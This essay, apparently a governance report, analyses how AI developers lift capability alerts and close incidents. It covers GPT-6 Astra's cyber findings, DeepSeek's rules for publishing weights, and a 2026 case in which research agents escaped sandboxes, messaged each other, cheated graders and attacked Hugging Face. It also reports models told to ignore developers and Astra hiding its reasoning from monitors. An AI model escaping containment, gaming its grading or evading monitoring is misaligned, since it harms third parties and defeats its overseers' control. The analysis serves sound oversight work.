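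A developer can also change the model so that the original finding no longer applies. Alibaba and Tencent are among the Chinese developers that have released advanced models with reduced offensive cyber abilities, according to Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*. To lift an alert on this basis, a developer would have to show that the ability is hard to restore. AiF's *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой?* notes that attackers have already retrained downloadable models to remove their built-in limits. Testers should therefore try to restore the ability by retraining the altered model, at least if the developer plans to publish the weights.

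### Safeguards that lower the risk: GPT-6 Astra

A developer can lift much of a restriction while the alert stays in force, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. After a few days of internal tests, OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. A model meets the Critical threshold if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal.

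This was a precautionary classification, in which a developer treats a model as over the threshold because it can't show that the model is below it. OpenAI said it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 18 August OpenAI still described the evidence as preliminary.

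OpenAI confirmed the finding on 1 September. During a test on recently disclosed flaws, Astra had found two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack. Experts also had it work on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built an attack that ran commands on the host computer when the browser opened a web file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control.

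These trials come much closer to the threshold than a benchmark does, because they involved real, well-protected software. But the threshold refers to "many" such systems, and OpenAI described only two expert trials. OpenAI was right to extrapolate, because a mistake would have led to unnecessary safeguards. A developer that lifted an alert after Astra had failed against two systems would also be extrapolating, but its mistake could let a dangerous model through.

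To release Astra, OpenAI had to address the danger of someone using the model for an attack and the danger of the model attacking something on its own. Its framework lists arguments that a developer might make about each. One argument against the second danger is that the model can't carry out tasks by itself. OpenAI could hardly use this argument for Astra, because the Critical threshold describes a model that works without human help. It relied on several others.

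| Argument for releasing Astra | OpenAI's evidence on 1 September | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses to help attackers | It refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests, which use tricks to get past safeguards. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% | Other safeguards must stop the remaining 8.5% |
| Monitoring catches misuse | Automated classifiers, later checks and closer monitoring of high-risk users | OpenAI gave no success rate |
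| Only trusted people get the strongest functions | A small group of testers first, then access through Daybreak Blue | The vetting must keep attackers out |
| The model stays within its limits | It never took the bait in tests that invited it to attack the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of them | The model may recognise the tests |
| Monitoring stops a model that exceeds its limits | Classifiers check its reasoning and actions and stop suspicious activity | The model may hide its reasoning |

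The last two arguments are not fully independent. The bait tests are directly relevant because OpenAI based them on the Hugging Face break-in, using the hardest tasks from the evaluation in which it happened. But Transformer reports that the system card describes Astra as much harder to monitor than earlier models and able to alter its visible reasoning to hide incriminating information. If Astra avoided the bait because it recognised a test, it might also hide its intentions from the monitors that read its reasoning. This possibility makes a perfect score on the bait tests less reassuring, though it doesn't show that Astra would misbehave.

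The share of requests that got through OpenAI's refusal layer fell from 41% with the earlier model to 8.5%. That is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that the remaining risk is low enough, and OpenAI has more than one standard for that. It approved the release under its Preparedness Framework, which covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths. Its Frontier Governance Framework covers single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack on hospitals that killed 200 people would count only under the second framework, so safeguards could meet one standard but not the other.

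OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that OpenAI at first allowed only defensive tasks, such as checking code for flaws, and blocked more dangerous ones, such as writing exploits. Trusted users were to get more access later. The company warned that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, some of it unrelated to security, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) also reported. ChatGPT users might have to review an action before the model continued. For customers who connected their own software to Astra, the task would stop.

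OpenAI's *Safety overview*, published on the day of release, still classified Astra as Critical. OpenAI had lifted the restriction for particular uses and users but kept the alert in place. This is a good model for other developers, because a company can open the safest uses first without having to prove that every use is safe. OpenAI could also move quickly because it had started on the safeguards while the finding was still precautionary. It released Astra 27 days after announcing the alert but only two days after confirming it.

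The approval applies to a particular form of release. OpenAI requires a new assessment if a significant change, such as letting customers retrain a model or publishing its weights, means the old one no longer applies. Google considers the scale of a release when it estimates residual risk. Google also requires a safety case for a model at a critical level. This is a structured argument that the model is safe enough for a stated use, so a safety case for a thousand vetted customers would not justify opening the same model to everyone.

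### DeepSeek's conditions for publishing weights

DeepSeek faces a harder version of this problem because it usually publishes its models' weights. On 3 December 2026 it released a summary of its policy on severe risks, which covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. DeepSeek assigns each model a level in each area, as ITHome's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* and AiF describe.

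| Level | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best model with published weights | DeepSeek may publish |
| L2 | Equal to or above that model, but below the world's best | Analysis against "red lines", strict measures to reduce risk, a test without guardrails and approval by an ethics committee. DeepSeek also considers a staged release |
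| L3 | Equal to or above the world's best | Analysis showing a sufficient safety margin between the residual risk and the red lines, with an internal record |

At L3, DeepSeek keeps the weights private unless it can show a safety margin. If it can't, it may delay publication, substitute another version of the model or restrict particular abilities, according to Inc. Russia. DeepSeek judges access through its website separately, since it can monitor requests and improve its safeguards while the model runs on its own servers.

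The condition is only as reliable as the red lines it depends on. Actualno reports that DeepSeek acknowledges these rest mainly on expert judgement and an international discussion that has only begun. DeepSeek also keeps the record of the safety margin internally, so an outsider can't check whether a model met the condition or by how much. Chinese developers have rarely published such evidence. Actualno cites an October 2026 analysis by SemiAnalysis, a research firm, which found published safety results for only 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies.

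DeepSeek has not said that it will withhold any particular model. In July its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told investors that even the most powerful models would be open, according to AiF. The first L3 model will show whether the new condition can delay a release.

### Changes in the world

Whether a model meets a capability threshold can depend on the defenses it faces as well as on its own skills. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks refers to "hardened" targets, meaning well-protected ones, and the best protection improves over time. A model that could break into such systems in 2026 might fail against those of 2029, and it would then no longer meet the threshold even though its code-writing skills had not changed.

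Repairing the flaws a model has already found is not enough to lift the alert. OpenAI reported the two previously unknown flaws from Astra's test to the software's maintainers. Once they issue a repair and users install it, those two flaws are harmless, but Astra can still find others. Many organisations also take months to install repairs, and some old equipment never receives them.

Defenders could estimate how many flaws remain by having the model search the same software twice, independently. If each search finds 50 flaws and 10 of them appear in both, the second search has found a fifth of the flaws from the first. That suggests it finds about a fifth of all the flaws, so the total would be about 250, and repairing the 90 different flaws from the two searches would leave about 160. Biologists estimate animal populations this way, but here the estimate is probably too low because both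 searches will tend to find the easiest flaws. To lift an alert, a developer would need repeated searches of up-to-date systems to find almost nothing, and would have to keep searching as programmers added new code.

This route is more promising for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. Google recommends only moderate security for the weights of a model with dangerous cyber capabilities, partly because automated defence and social adaptation could limit the harm from a leak. It notes that defences against some chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats are hard to build. A software company can fix a flaw and distribute the fix within days, whereas a vaccine for a new pathogen takes far longer to develop and produce.

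A competitor's release of a stronger model is a poor reason to lift an alert. DeepSeek's levels depend on what other models can do. If DeepSeek reassessed an unchanged L3 model after such a release, the model could drop to L2, and it would drop to L1 once someone published the weights of a better model. The original model would be just as useful to an attacker as before. DeepSeek could reasonably argue that an attacker would choose the better model anyway. That might justify loosening a restriction, since the additional harm would be small, but it doesn't show that the model is safe.

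OpenAI and Google avoid this problem in their definitions of some dangerous abilities. OpenAI compares the help a model gives a novice trying to make a biological weapon with the help available from 2021 tools. Google measures the additional harm from misuse relative to a world without generative AI. Under either definition, a competitor's release can't cancel the finding. Google does consider other public models later, when it decides whether the residual risk is acceptable, and OpenAI's competitor clause serves a similar purpose. Separating the finding about capabilities from the decision about risk is useful because the alert still describes what the model can do, even if a company loosens its safeguards in response to competition.

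### Withdrawing the model

A developer can avoid proving that a model is safe by taking it out of use. OpenAI deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key role in the Hugging Face break-in, according to Fortune (2026). The deactivation followed an incident rather than a capability alert, but it would also remove the reason for an alert if nobody could run the model again.

Switching a model off isn't enough to justify lifting the alert. The weights may still be on the developer's servers, along with earlier versions saved during training, and outside testers may have separate access. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework includes storing a model among the activities that can create severe risks. Someone who stole the weights of a deactivated model could run it. The developer should therefore either keep the security controls until it has deleted every copy, or keep the alert in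 force for as long as it stores one.

A decision to lift the alert also has to account for models derived from the original. Developers often train a smaller model to imitate a larger one, and the smaller model may acquire some of the dangerous ability. OpenAI normally requires no additional safety measures for a model derived from one that it has judged to be below its High threshold. That exemption doesn't cover models derived from a Critical model, so OpenAI would have to assess them separately. A developer can't withdraw a model once it has published the weights. AiF points out that people who have already downloaded DeepSeek's older models can keep using them whatever the company decides.

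Shelving a release is a weaker step because the developer can still use the model internally or release it later. Any capability alert therefore stays in place, and the developer still needs closing conditions in case it decides to release the model after all.

### Downgrading a finding under the current frameworks

The leading frameworks say much more about reaching a capability threshold than about reversing a finding. The closest provisions differ considerably between developers.

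| Developer | When the evidence is unclear | What could lower the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Google | For stealth and situational awareness, the tracked level applies if Google can't rule out that the model could seriously undermine human control | A new assessment, or a new alert threshold if the model is still far from the critical level |
| OpenAI | It has treated models as over a threshold when it couldn't rule this out | The Safety Advisory Group can determine that a model has not crossed the threshold |
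| Anthropic | It activated its ASL-3 safeguards without knowing whether they were necessary, but later cleared Claude Opus 4.6 of a threshold that was hard to rule out | Better evidence, or a new version of the policy with a higher threshold |
| DeepSeek | The weights of an L3 model stay private without a proven safety margin | Stronger models from other developers, if DeepSeek reassesses the model |

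Google's procedure is the most explicit, but it applies to an alert threshold, which a model can reach long before the critical level. For a model that has reached the critical level, Google describes how to make the residual risk acceptable. OpenAI's group could presumably reverse an earlier decision through its ordinary procedure, but the examples of its decisions in the framework all concern a model awaiting its first deployment and don't include a standard for overturning a previous finding.

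Such a standard matters because a developer can change which models count as dangerous without any change in the models, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it replaced its threshold for automating AI research with a higher one. A developer may have good reasons to redefine a threshold, but if an alert ends because of a new definition rather than new evidence, the developer should say so in the announcement. It could also publish the result under both definitions for a time.

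A precautionary classification should be the easiest kind to reverse, because it rests on uncertainty that more testing can reduce. However, it's not clear that any developer has ever formally withdrawn one. OpenAI confirmed its precautionary finding about Astra within 25 days, but a single case is little evidence of how often such findings turn out to be wrong.

Developers may have little reason to withdraw a precautionary classification even when they could. OpenAI expects to reuse many safeguards from one release to the next, so keeping them on an older model may cost less than the tests that would justify removing them. By the time those tests are done, the company may have a more capable model that needs the safeguards anyway. A withdrawal would also look bad if someone later misused the model. These incentives make the classification likely to become permanent by default, although no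 study has tested this.

That outcome is cautious, but if developers never withdraw a precautionary finding, outsiders can't distinguish the models that proved dangerous from the ones that nobody tested further. A developer could prevent this by setting a date for an in-depth assessment when it raises the alert, and then publishing whether the finding is confirmed, withdrawn or still uncertain. If it is still uncertain, the classification stays in force and the developer sets another date.

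## Closing an incident: from containment to a verified repair

A developer can close an incident only when it knows that the activity has stopped and is unlikely to start again for the same reason. Whoever makes the decision needs answers to six questions, roughly in this order:

1. Has the activity stopped everywhere?
2. Have staff searched past logs for the same pattern?
3. Do investigators know the cause, and have they tested rival explanations?
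4. Does the repair address the cause, or only this instance of it?
5. Has the repair held against models at least as capable as the one involved?
6. Do the affected parties know what happened to them?

The order matters because searching past logs shows how widespread the problem is, which helps investigators find the cause, and nobody can design a lasting repair without knowing the cause. Notification is last on the list because it must be complete before closure, but it should begin as soon as the developer knows whom its system has affected.

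In the invented case of the agent that entered a supplier's server, the developer tested its fix before closing the incident. But it did not find out whether agents at the other 39 customers had also used passwords from log files, or whether the supplier knew that an agent had entered its server.

Computer security teams have been closing incidents for much longer than AI developers have. Their standard American guide is SP 800-61, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In the 2012 edition, responders who find more affected machines analyse those too. During recovery, they return systems to normal operation, confirm that they work and, if necessary, monitor them more closely. Under the 2025 edition, an organisation declares the end of recovery using criteria it chooses itself.

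Most of this applies to AI, but a return to normal operation is less reassuring when the attacker was an AI agent. A security team can delete malicious software from a server, but a model's tendency to break rules lies in its weights, and other models with similar training may share it. Restoring the system to its normal state may also restore the conditions in which the incident began.

O'Brien, Ee and Williams adapted this kind of guidance to AI in *Deployment Corrections* (2023). They proposed that developers prepare a range of responses, from limiting particular users to withdrawing a model, with recovery and follow-up as the final stage. They focused mainly on models that prove dangerous after release, but the most serious incident OpenAI has disclosed began in its own tests.

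### Thirty minutes to rule out a false alarm

Staff must decide whether a warning is real, a step called triage, before any of the six questions arises. OpenAI described how it does this on 18 August 2026. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at each token (piece of text) it produces and pass anything worrying to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning more closely. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they conclusively show within 30 minutes that the warning is false.

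The burden of proof therefore falls on anyone who wants the activity to continue. Suppose that 100 top-priority flags include 10 real violations, and that within 30 minutes staff can clear 60 of the 90 false flags and confirm 5 of the real ones. Under OpenAI's rule, staff pause the 40 activities they have not cleared, 30 of them needlessly. If they had to prove a flag true before pausing, they would pause only 5 activities, and the other 5 real violations would continue. The needless pauses are reasonable when a violation could mean a break-in at another company, but they also pressure staff to clear flags too easily.

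The monitoring covers tests and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in which models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above use tools. For Astra, it covers all tool use. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes computing power equal to roughly 20% of what is used to run the monitored models.

OpenAI also aims to issue the alert within 30 minutes of the system noticing the activity. With another half hour allowed for the pause, an hour could pass before the work stops, which is a long time for software. By November the company could carry out the pause itself much faster. The Japanese report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes a control that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. Work also stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, which avoids waiting for a human decision,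 otherwise by far the slowest step.

If staff prove that a flag is false, the matter is over. Otherwise the pause begins, and OpenAI's description of the rule doesn't cover what would end it.

### The July 2026 break-in

OpenAI had responded to an early stage of the Hugging Face incident and resumed testing before its agents attacked Hugging Face. The company describes the incident in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

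In May and June OpenAI was training several research models that it didn't intend to release. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. In many runs they weren't allowed to access the internet or contact one another, but they could install software from a shared internal server. On 12 May an agent left a note there asking other agents for a missing file, and agents began using the server as a message board. On 26 May an agent reached the internet through the server.

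By 4 July the agents' heavy use had caused the server to fail, and the next day OpenAI opened a security incident. The security team blocked a known route to administrator rights, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the server. OpenAI then resumed its tests of hacking ability. By 8 July agents had found new ways to reach the internet and set up another message board.

Agents soon began attacking outsiders. On 9 July an agent broke into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform. On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face credentials exposed on the public internet, and the next day agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. They spread through more of its systems on 12 July and obtained limited private data. From 13 July agents also attacked OpenAI's own networks.

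Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests, and on 20 July it connected the intrusion with its own agents. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July, and Fortune reported the same sequence of disclosures the next day. Later that week, OpenAI told Fortune that it was conducting a review with external advisers, overseen by its Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, the same day that METR and Redwood Research published an independent investigation of the models' behaviour.

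| Question | Response of 5 July | Response from 19 July |
|---|---|---|
| Had the activity stopped? | Only briefly. Agents were back on the internet by 8 July | OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July, then paused other research runs that could execute code or use the internet |
| Had staff searched past logs? | The leaders of the response didn't know the significance of activity that colleagues had seen in May | The search was still going on in October |
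| Did investigators know the cause? | No | OpenAI published its explanation on 26 August |
| Did the repair address the cause? | No, it closed known holes | Partly, by 26 August |
| Had it held against strong models? | No, agents got round it within days | OpenAI reported tests with its strongest models on 23 October |
| Did the affected parties know? | By 8 July OpenAI had told the maker of the server software about one flaw | Hugging Face knew by 21 July, and more than 100 organisations by 26 September |

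OpenAI's August report explained the incident, but the company could not yet close the case by these standards because it was still searching its records and strengthening its systems.

### Searching past records

In late May an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. The people who led the 5 July response did not know that the board existed or that communication between agents was significant. If they had searched earlier records, they might have realised they were dealing with more than an overloaded server.

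Rebuilding the server also cleared the message board. Investigators later dated the board's first entry, so OpenAI evidently had other records, but a response team shouldn't rely on having them and should copy the evidence before it repairs anything.

A search that covers only the system and period of the known incident is likely to miss related cases. On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, the earliest from the previous October. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes agents that uploaded a workbook to public websites so that other agents could retrieve it, despite instructions to use only local files. In another case, OpenAI found 27 summaries in which models recording their own work had told themselves to ignore messages from developers. Some of these cases involve the same behaviour as the July incident, but a search for communication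 between agents might miss others.

Relevant evidence may also exist outside the company. In August OpenAI reported that two outside testing partners had found model activity that exceeded the intended limits of their tests. A search of OpenAI's own logs might have missed that activity.

For its full review, OpenAI was searching about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data and expected to need months, according to Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 organisations over rogue AI agent activity* (2026). Nobody can read that much material, so the result depends on how well the automated search works.

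A developer can estimate how many incidents a search has missed by withholding some known incidents from the people who design it. Suppose the developer withholds 20, and the search finds 15 of them. If the search also finds 90 new incidents, there are probably about 120 new incidents in total, of which about 30 remain undiscovered. The real number may be higher because, as with software flaws, the easy cases turn up first.

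Before closing an incident, staff should search every run that shared the suspected cause, including runs with other models. Requiring them to examine everything the company has ever logged would be unreasonable. If they find something unrelated, the developer can open a separate case with its own closing conditions.

### Testing explanations of the cause

The first explanation of an incident is often incomplete. Fortune's early coverage described the attack on Hugging Face as an attempt to steal the answers to a test. OpenAI later found that most agents had already obtained the correct answer to their task by cheating. They believed the grading software would also check whether they had used the intended method, so in many cases they continued the attack for days after finding the answer. The software did not check this, and the attack did not raise their scores.

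The agents' motive affects the repair. If they had wanted only the answers, OpenAI could have concentrated on hiding the answers better. That would have done little about agents that already had the answers and were worried about how the software would grade them.

OpenAI identified four patterns of behaviour behind the incident: cheating to obtain higher scores, persisting with apparently impossible tasks, communicating without permission and adopting goals from other agents. It has good evidence of the persistence. The test, ExploitGym, had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

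That figure could have another explanation. OpenAI also found that the incident mainly involved agents that used extremely large amounts of reasoning. An agent with an unsolvable task works for longer, so it has more time to come across the message board, whether or not the task's impossibility affects its behaviour. To separate the two explanations, investigators could give some agents long but solvable tasks and others unsolvable tasks with a strict time limit. If the agents with long, solvable tasks misbehave just as often, training models to give up on impossible tasks will not be enough.

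People also disagree about whether to blame the models or the security around them. Fried and Sabin report that many security experts think basic controls could have prevented many of these incidents. Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, told them that weak controls and unexpectedly rapid progress in the models were both responsible. An OpenAI experiment supports the view that a model's surroundings matter. Giving a model the instructions and supporting software it uses in ChatGPT could reduce its tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. But the tendency was still in the model, and OpenAI found that cheating and unauthorised communication both increased during a training run that contributed to the research model.

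Investigators may never settle on a single cause. A developer could still close the incident if its repairs cover every explanation the evidence supports, but it should record that the cause is uncertain. A later incident may show which explanation was right.

### Repairing the cause and testing the repair

OpenAI quarantined the weights of the research model that had driven the attack. But agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol had also reproduced part of the attack and copied private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. If two models misbehave in the same setting, removing one of them addresses only one instance of the underlying problem.

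The broader repairs match the causes fairly well. The last column lists suggested tests that a decision-maker could ask to see.

| Contributing cause | Repair that OpenAI described in August | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Agents cheated to raise their scores | Grading that considers how an agent completed a task | Less cheating on tasks unlike those in the incident |
| Agents persisted with impossible tasks | Rewards for asking for clarification or stopping safely | Agents stop when testers give them unsolvable tasks |
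| Agents communicated without permission | Stronger isolation of research runs | Strong models try to exchange messages and fail |
| Agents adopted one another's goals | Training to distrust unauthorised instructions | Agents ignore instructions that testers plant |
| Monitors did not run on the tests | Mandatory monitoring when capable models use tools in tests or reinforcement learning | Staged violations set off alerts in every kind of run |

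OpenAI told Fortune in August that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". General safeguards are often better than a narrow fix, but they make it harder to tell whether a particular cause still needs attention. A list like the one above would solve that problem if the developer kept it up to date and published the results.

OpenAI tested its monitors on records of the incident and concluded that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is useful evidence, but it may overstate how well the system would catch the next incident. The investigators had used what they learned from this incident to make the monitors better at finding such behaviour, and a monitor usually does better on a case that helped its designers than on an unfamiliar one.

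A repair also has to withstand attempts to get round it, so the test should use the most capable model that will run in the repaired environment. The research model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and a sandbox that holds against a model of that kind could still fail against Astra, which is better at finding unknown flaws. The test should also set the safeguards as low as they will be in real tests, and give the model enough time and computing power to keep looking for flaws.

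Such a test could itself cause an incident if the model escapes. Running it without an internet connection and with imitation targets is much safer. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, reports that the company used its strongest models to attack its strengthened containment.

OpenAI had another failure before it published those results. On 20 September, a research model in training found a gap in the network isolation and gained limited internet access, ITHome reports. OpenAI again halted the training and testing of its most capable models. The model may have used a different gap from the one the agents used in July, but its behaviour was similar enough to cast doubt on any claim that OpenAI had finished the repair by August.

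### Telling the people affected

The victim of an AI incident may have evidence that the developer lacks, and may not know who attacked it. Hugging Face detected the intrusion in its systems, but OpenAI had the records of what its agents did. Each company needed information from the other to determine what the agents had taken and whether any access remained.

A useful notice includes the dates, the systems and data involved, the location of any copies, and enough technical detail for the recipient to check its own logs. The private test data in a public dataset remained a problem after the agents had stopped, for as long as other people could download it. On 25 July Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he had asked OpenAI to release the details of the attack so that others in the industry could study them, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’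 in wake of OpenAI attack*. He had also asked for computing resources worth $100 million to help build defences.

The later review showed that many more organisations needed to know. Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* reports that OpenAI had notified more than 100 by 26 September, including four Australian government bodies. OpenAI still considers the break-in at Hugging Face the most severe case. In some of the others, it said, models had used internet access in unintended ways or had lacked suitable restrictions.

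In June, an OpenAI agent gained access to an online portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government learned of this only in September. For about three months, officials had no notice that would have prompted them to check what the agent had seen or look for the same weakness elsewhere. Many organisations also delete old logs, so a late notice can arrive after the recipient's own evidence is gone. To prevent such delays, developers need better ways to find incidents and a deadline for reporting those they have found.

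OpenAI introduced deadlines for public disclosure in September. Once it classifies a case as ready, it publishes within 6 business days, or within 12 if the case needs a minor investigation. Complex cases involving third parties take longer, although OpenAI may issue an early notice. A longer wait is defensible when third parties still have to fix a weakness, but they should get a private warning immediately. The law sets separate deadlines for telling regulators.

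The number of people affected is also in dispute. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. He called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The state also claims that some of the cases OpenAI had reported to organisations involved employees' personal data, according to Inc. Russia. OpenAI rejects the accusation that it systematically neglected safety. No court has tested these allegations yet, but they're a reason not to treat OpenAI's own list of affected parties as final.

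### What OpenAI's rules say about ending a response

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026, two days after an agent first reached the internet through the shared server. Section 2.6 outlines an internal plan for responding to safety incidents. Staff assess a possible incident and decide how severe it is. Response teams contain it and investigate its root cause, scope and impact. After the investigation, OpenAI starts on longer-term solutions to the root causes and may hold a retrospective "if needed" to record lessons and deal with unfinished tasks.

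The section covers containment, cause and repair, but it sets no condition for closing an incident and doesn't require anyone to test the repair. It provides for telling outsiders when the law requires it or OpenAI thinks it advisable. Because the retrospective is optional, some tasks could remain unfinished after the response team has moved on.

In August OpenAI said it was adding clearer rules to the plan on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. Naming who approves a restart is an improvement, but restarting a run doesn't close the incident.

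OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, gives early guidelines for the evidence the company should have before it continues training. The guidelines cover the investigation of incidents, so if OpenAI applies them strictly, an unexplained incident could delay the next training run. That would give staff a strong reason to finish the investigation. The fast stopping controls in OpenAI's post of 18 November help contain an incident, but they can't establish that it is over.

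A closing condition based on the six questions could be quite short:

> We will close this incident when we have stopped the activity, searched every run that shared its cause and repaired each cause we found. Our most capable model must have tried and failed to defeat the repair. Everyone affected must know what our system accessed. If the evidence on any of these points is missing or unclear, the incident stays open.

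The developer could still easily satisfy this requirement by defining the cause narrowly. If OpenAI had decided on 5 July that the cause was a single faulty route to administrator rights, it could have searched for uses of that route, blocked it, confirmed that its best model could no longer use it and closed the incident before the attack on Hugging Face began. Whoever approves the closure therefore has to challenge the definition of the cause as well as the evidence for the repair.

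## Why AI incidents lack a baseline like that of a disease

A developer may fix the cause of an incident and still find a few similar incidents afterwards, because almost nothing that millions of people use runs without fault. Someone then has to judge whether that number is ordinary or a sign that the fix failed. When a disease that never quite disappears flares up, epidemiologists make this judgment by comparing cases with a baseline, the number they would expect in ordinary conditions. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI incidents in general.

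### How epidemiologists calculate a normal level

To set a baseline for a disease, a health agency needs a fixed case definition, such as a positive laboratory test, so that it counts the same thing every week. It also needs the population size, because 20 cases mean something different in a town of 5,000 than in a city of 5 million. Doctors and laboratories must report cases consistently, and the agency needs counts from several past years.

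Suppose a district recorded 8, 11, 9, 13 and 9 cases of a disease in week 20 of the last five years. The average is 10 and the standard deviation, a measure of how much the counts vary, is 2. One simple rule puts the upper limit of normal at the average plus two standard deviations, which is 14. *Comparing malaria early detection methods in a declining transmission setting* tested this rule on malaria in northwestern Ethiopia. Many diseases are seasonal, so epidemiologists repeat the calculation for every week of the year. They call the resulting band of normal values the endemic channel.

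| Week | Expected cases | Upper limit | Cases this year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 14 | 12 | Normal |
| 21 | 10 | 14 | 19 | Too high |
| 22 | 9 | 13 | 27 | Too high |
| 23 | 9 | 13 | 15 | Too high |
| 24 | 8 | 12 | 11 | Normal |
| 25 | 8 | 12 | 7 | Normal |

The excess begins in week 21 and ends in week 24. Week 24 still has three more cases than expected, but ordinary variation could explain them. Agencies have separate rules for declaring an outbreak over.

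An outbreak in an earlier year can distort the baseline. If the last of the five counts for week 20 had been 40 instead of 9, the upper limit would rise from 14 to about 43, and this year's outbreak would look normal. The malaria study also tested a World Health Organization method that uses percentiles, which extreme years affect much less. With the same change, the 75th percentile would rise only from 11 to 13.

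The UK Health Security Agency uses a more elaborate method, the Flexible Farrington Algorithm, which *Adapting the Flexible Farrington Algorithm for daily situational awareness and alert system* explains. It fits a statistical model to five years of weekly counts, allowing for a long-term trend and the seasons, and gives less weight to past outbreaks. The agency sets the upper limit so that chance alone would push an ordinary week over it about once in 200 weeks. It then calculates an exceedance score:

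*X* = (observed cases − expected cases) / (upper limit − expected cases)

A score of 1 or more sets off an alarm. With the limits in the table, week 22 would score (27 − 9) / (13 − 9) = 4.5 and week 24 would score 0.75.

These methods only work if old and new counts measure the same thing. *Outbreak detection algorithms based on generalized linear model*, a review of such methods, advises against adding more years of past data to the model because data collection and reporting change over time. For AI incidents, even last year's figures may not be comparable with this year's.

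### What the incident databases count

The two best-known public collections of AI incidents are the AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD. They differ in what they include and how they find incidents.

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | Alleged harms and near harms involving an AI system | Actual harms ("incidents") and events that could plausibly lead to harm ("hazards") |
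| Source | Mostly news reports, which anyone can submit | News articles from Event Registry, a service that processes over 150,000 a day |
| Who decides | Human editors | Language models |
| Size | Entries numbered up to 1618 by the end of July 2026 | About 19,533 incidents and hazards in early December 2026 |

The OECD acknowledges in its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* that the monitor probably captures only a subset of events and does not verify the articles it uses. The same page estimates the daily number of new incidents and hazards at about 10 in one place and 30 in another.

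Some entries in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* are unlike the cases an epidemiologist would count. On 1 December 2026 it classed Nvidia and SpaceX's plan to put a data centre in orbit as a hazard, partly because of the financial risk. Another entry that day combined a British test, in which OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network, with real attacks on the Canadian government, and the software labelled the whole entry an incident. A separate entry covered what appear to be the same Canadian attacks, so the monitor probably counted them twice. The OECD adds articles to an entry for only four days and warns that later articles are likely to appear as a new event, so a case that stays in the news for months could produce several entries.

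Even two collections run by human editors can give different totals. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) compared the AI Incident Database with AIAAIC, another public collection, which also covers "controversies". On 5 May 2024, AIAAIC had 905 entries and the AI Incident Database had 657.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor probably draw on many of the same news sources. Agreement between them is therefore not independent confirmation, and both are likely to miss an incident that never reaches the press. Shared sources also make it hard to use the overlap between the two lists to estimate how many incidents are missing, because that calculation assumes two independent searches.

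The counting method can change as well. The OECD introduced its current system in November 2024 and has been reclassifying older entries to match. MIT uses language models to classify reports from the AI Incident Database, and its *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot that compared eight models with two human experts to check how consistent the models were. If a new classifier counts more reports as incidents than the old one did, switching to it immediately raises the recorded total.

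### The missing denominator

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, tried to apply disease surveillance to AI. They point out that a raw count mixes the true frequency of harm, the amount of use and the likelihood that somebody reports an incident. In its simplest form:

reported incidents = true rate × exposure × share reported

Exposure is the amount of use in which an incident could have occurred. If twice as many people use a system and nothing else changes, reported incidents double even though the system is no more dangerous.

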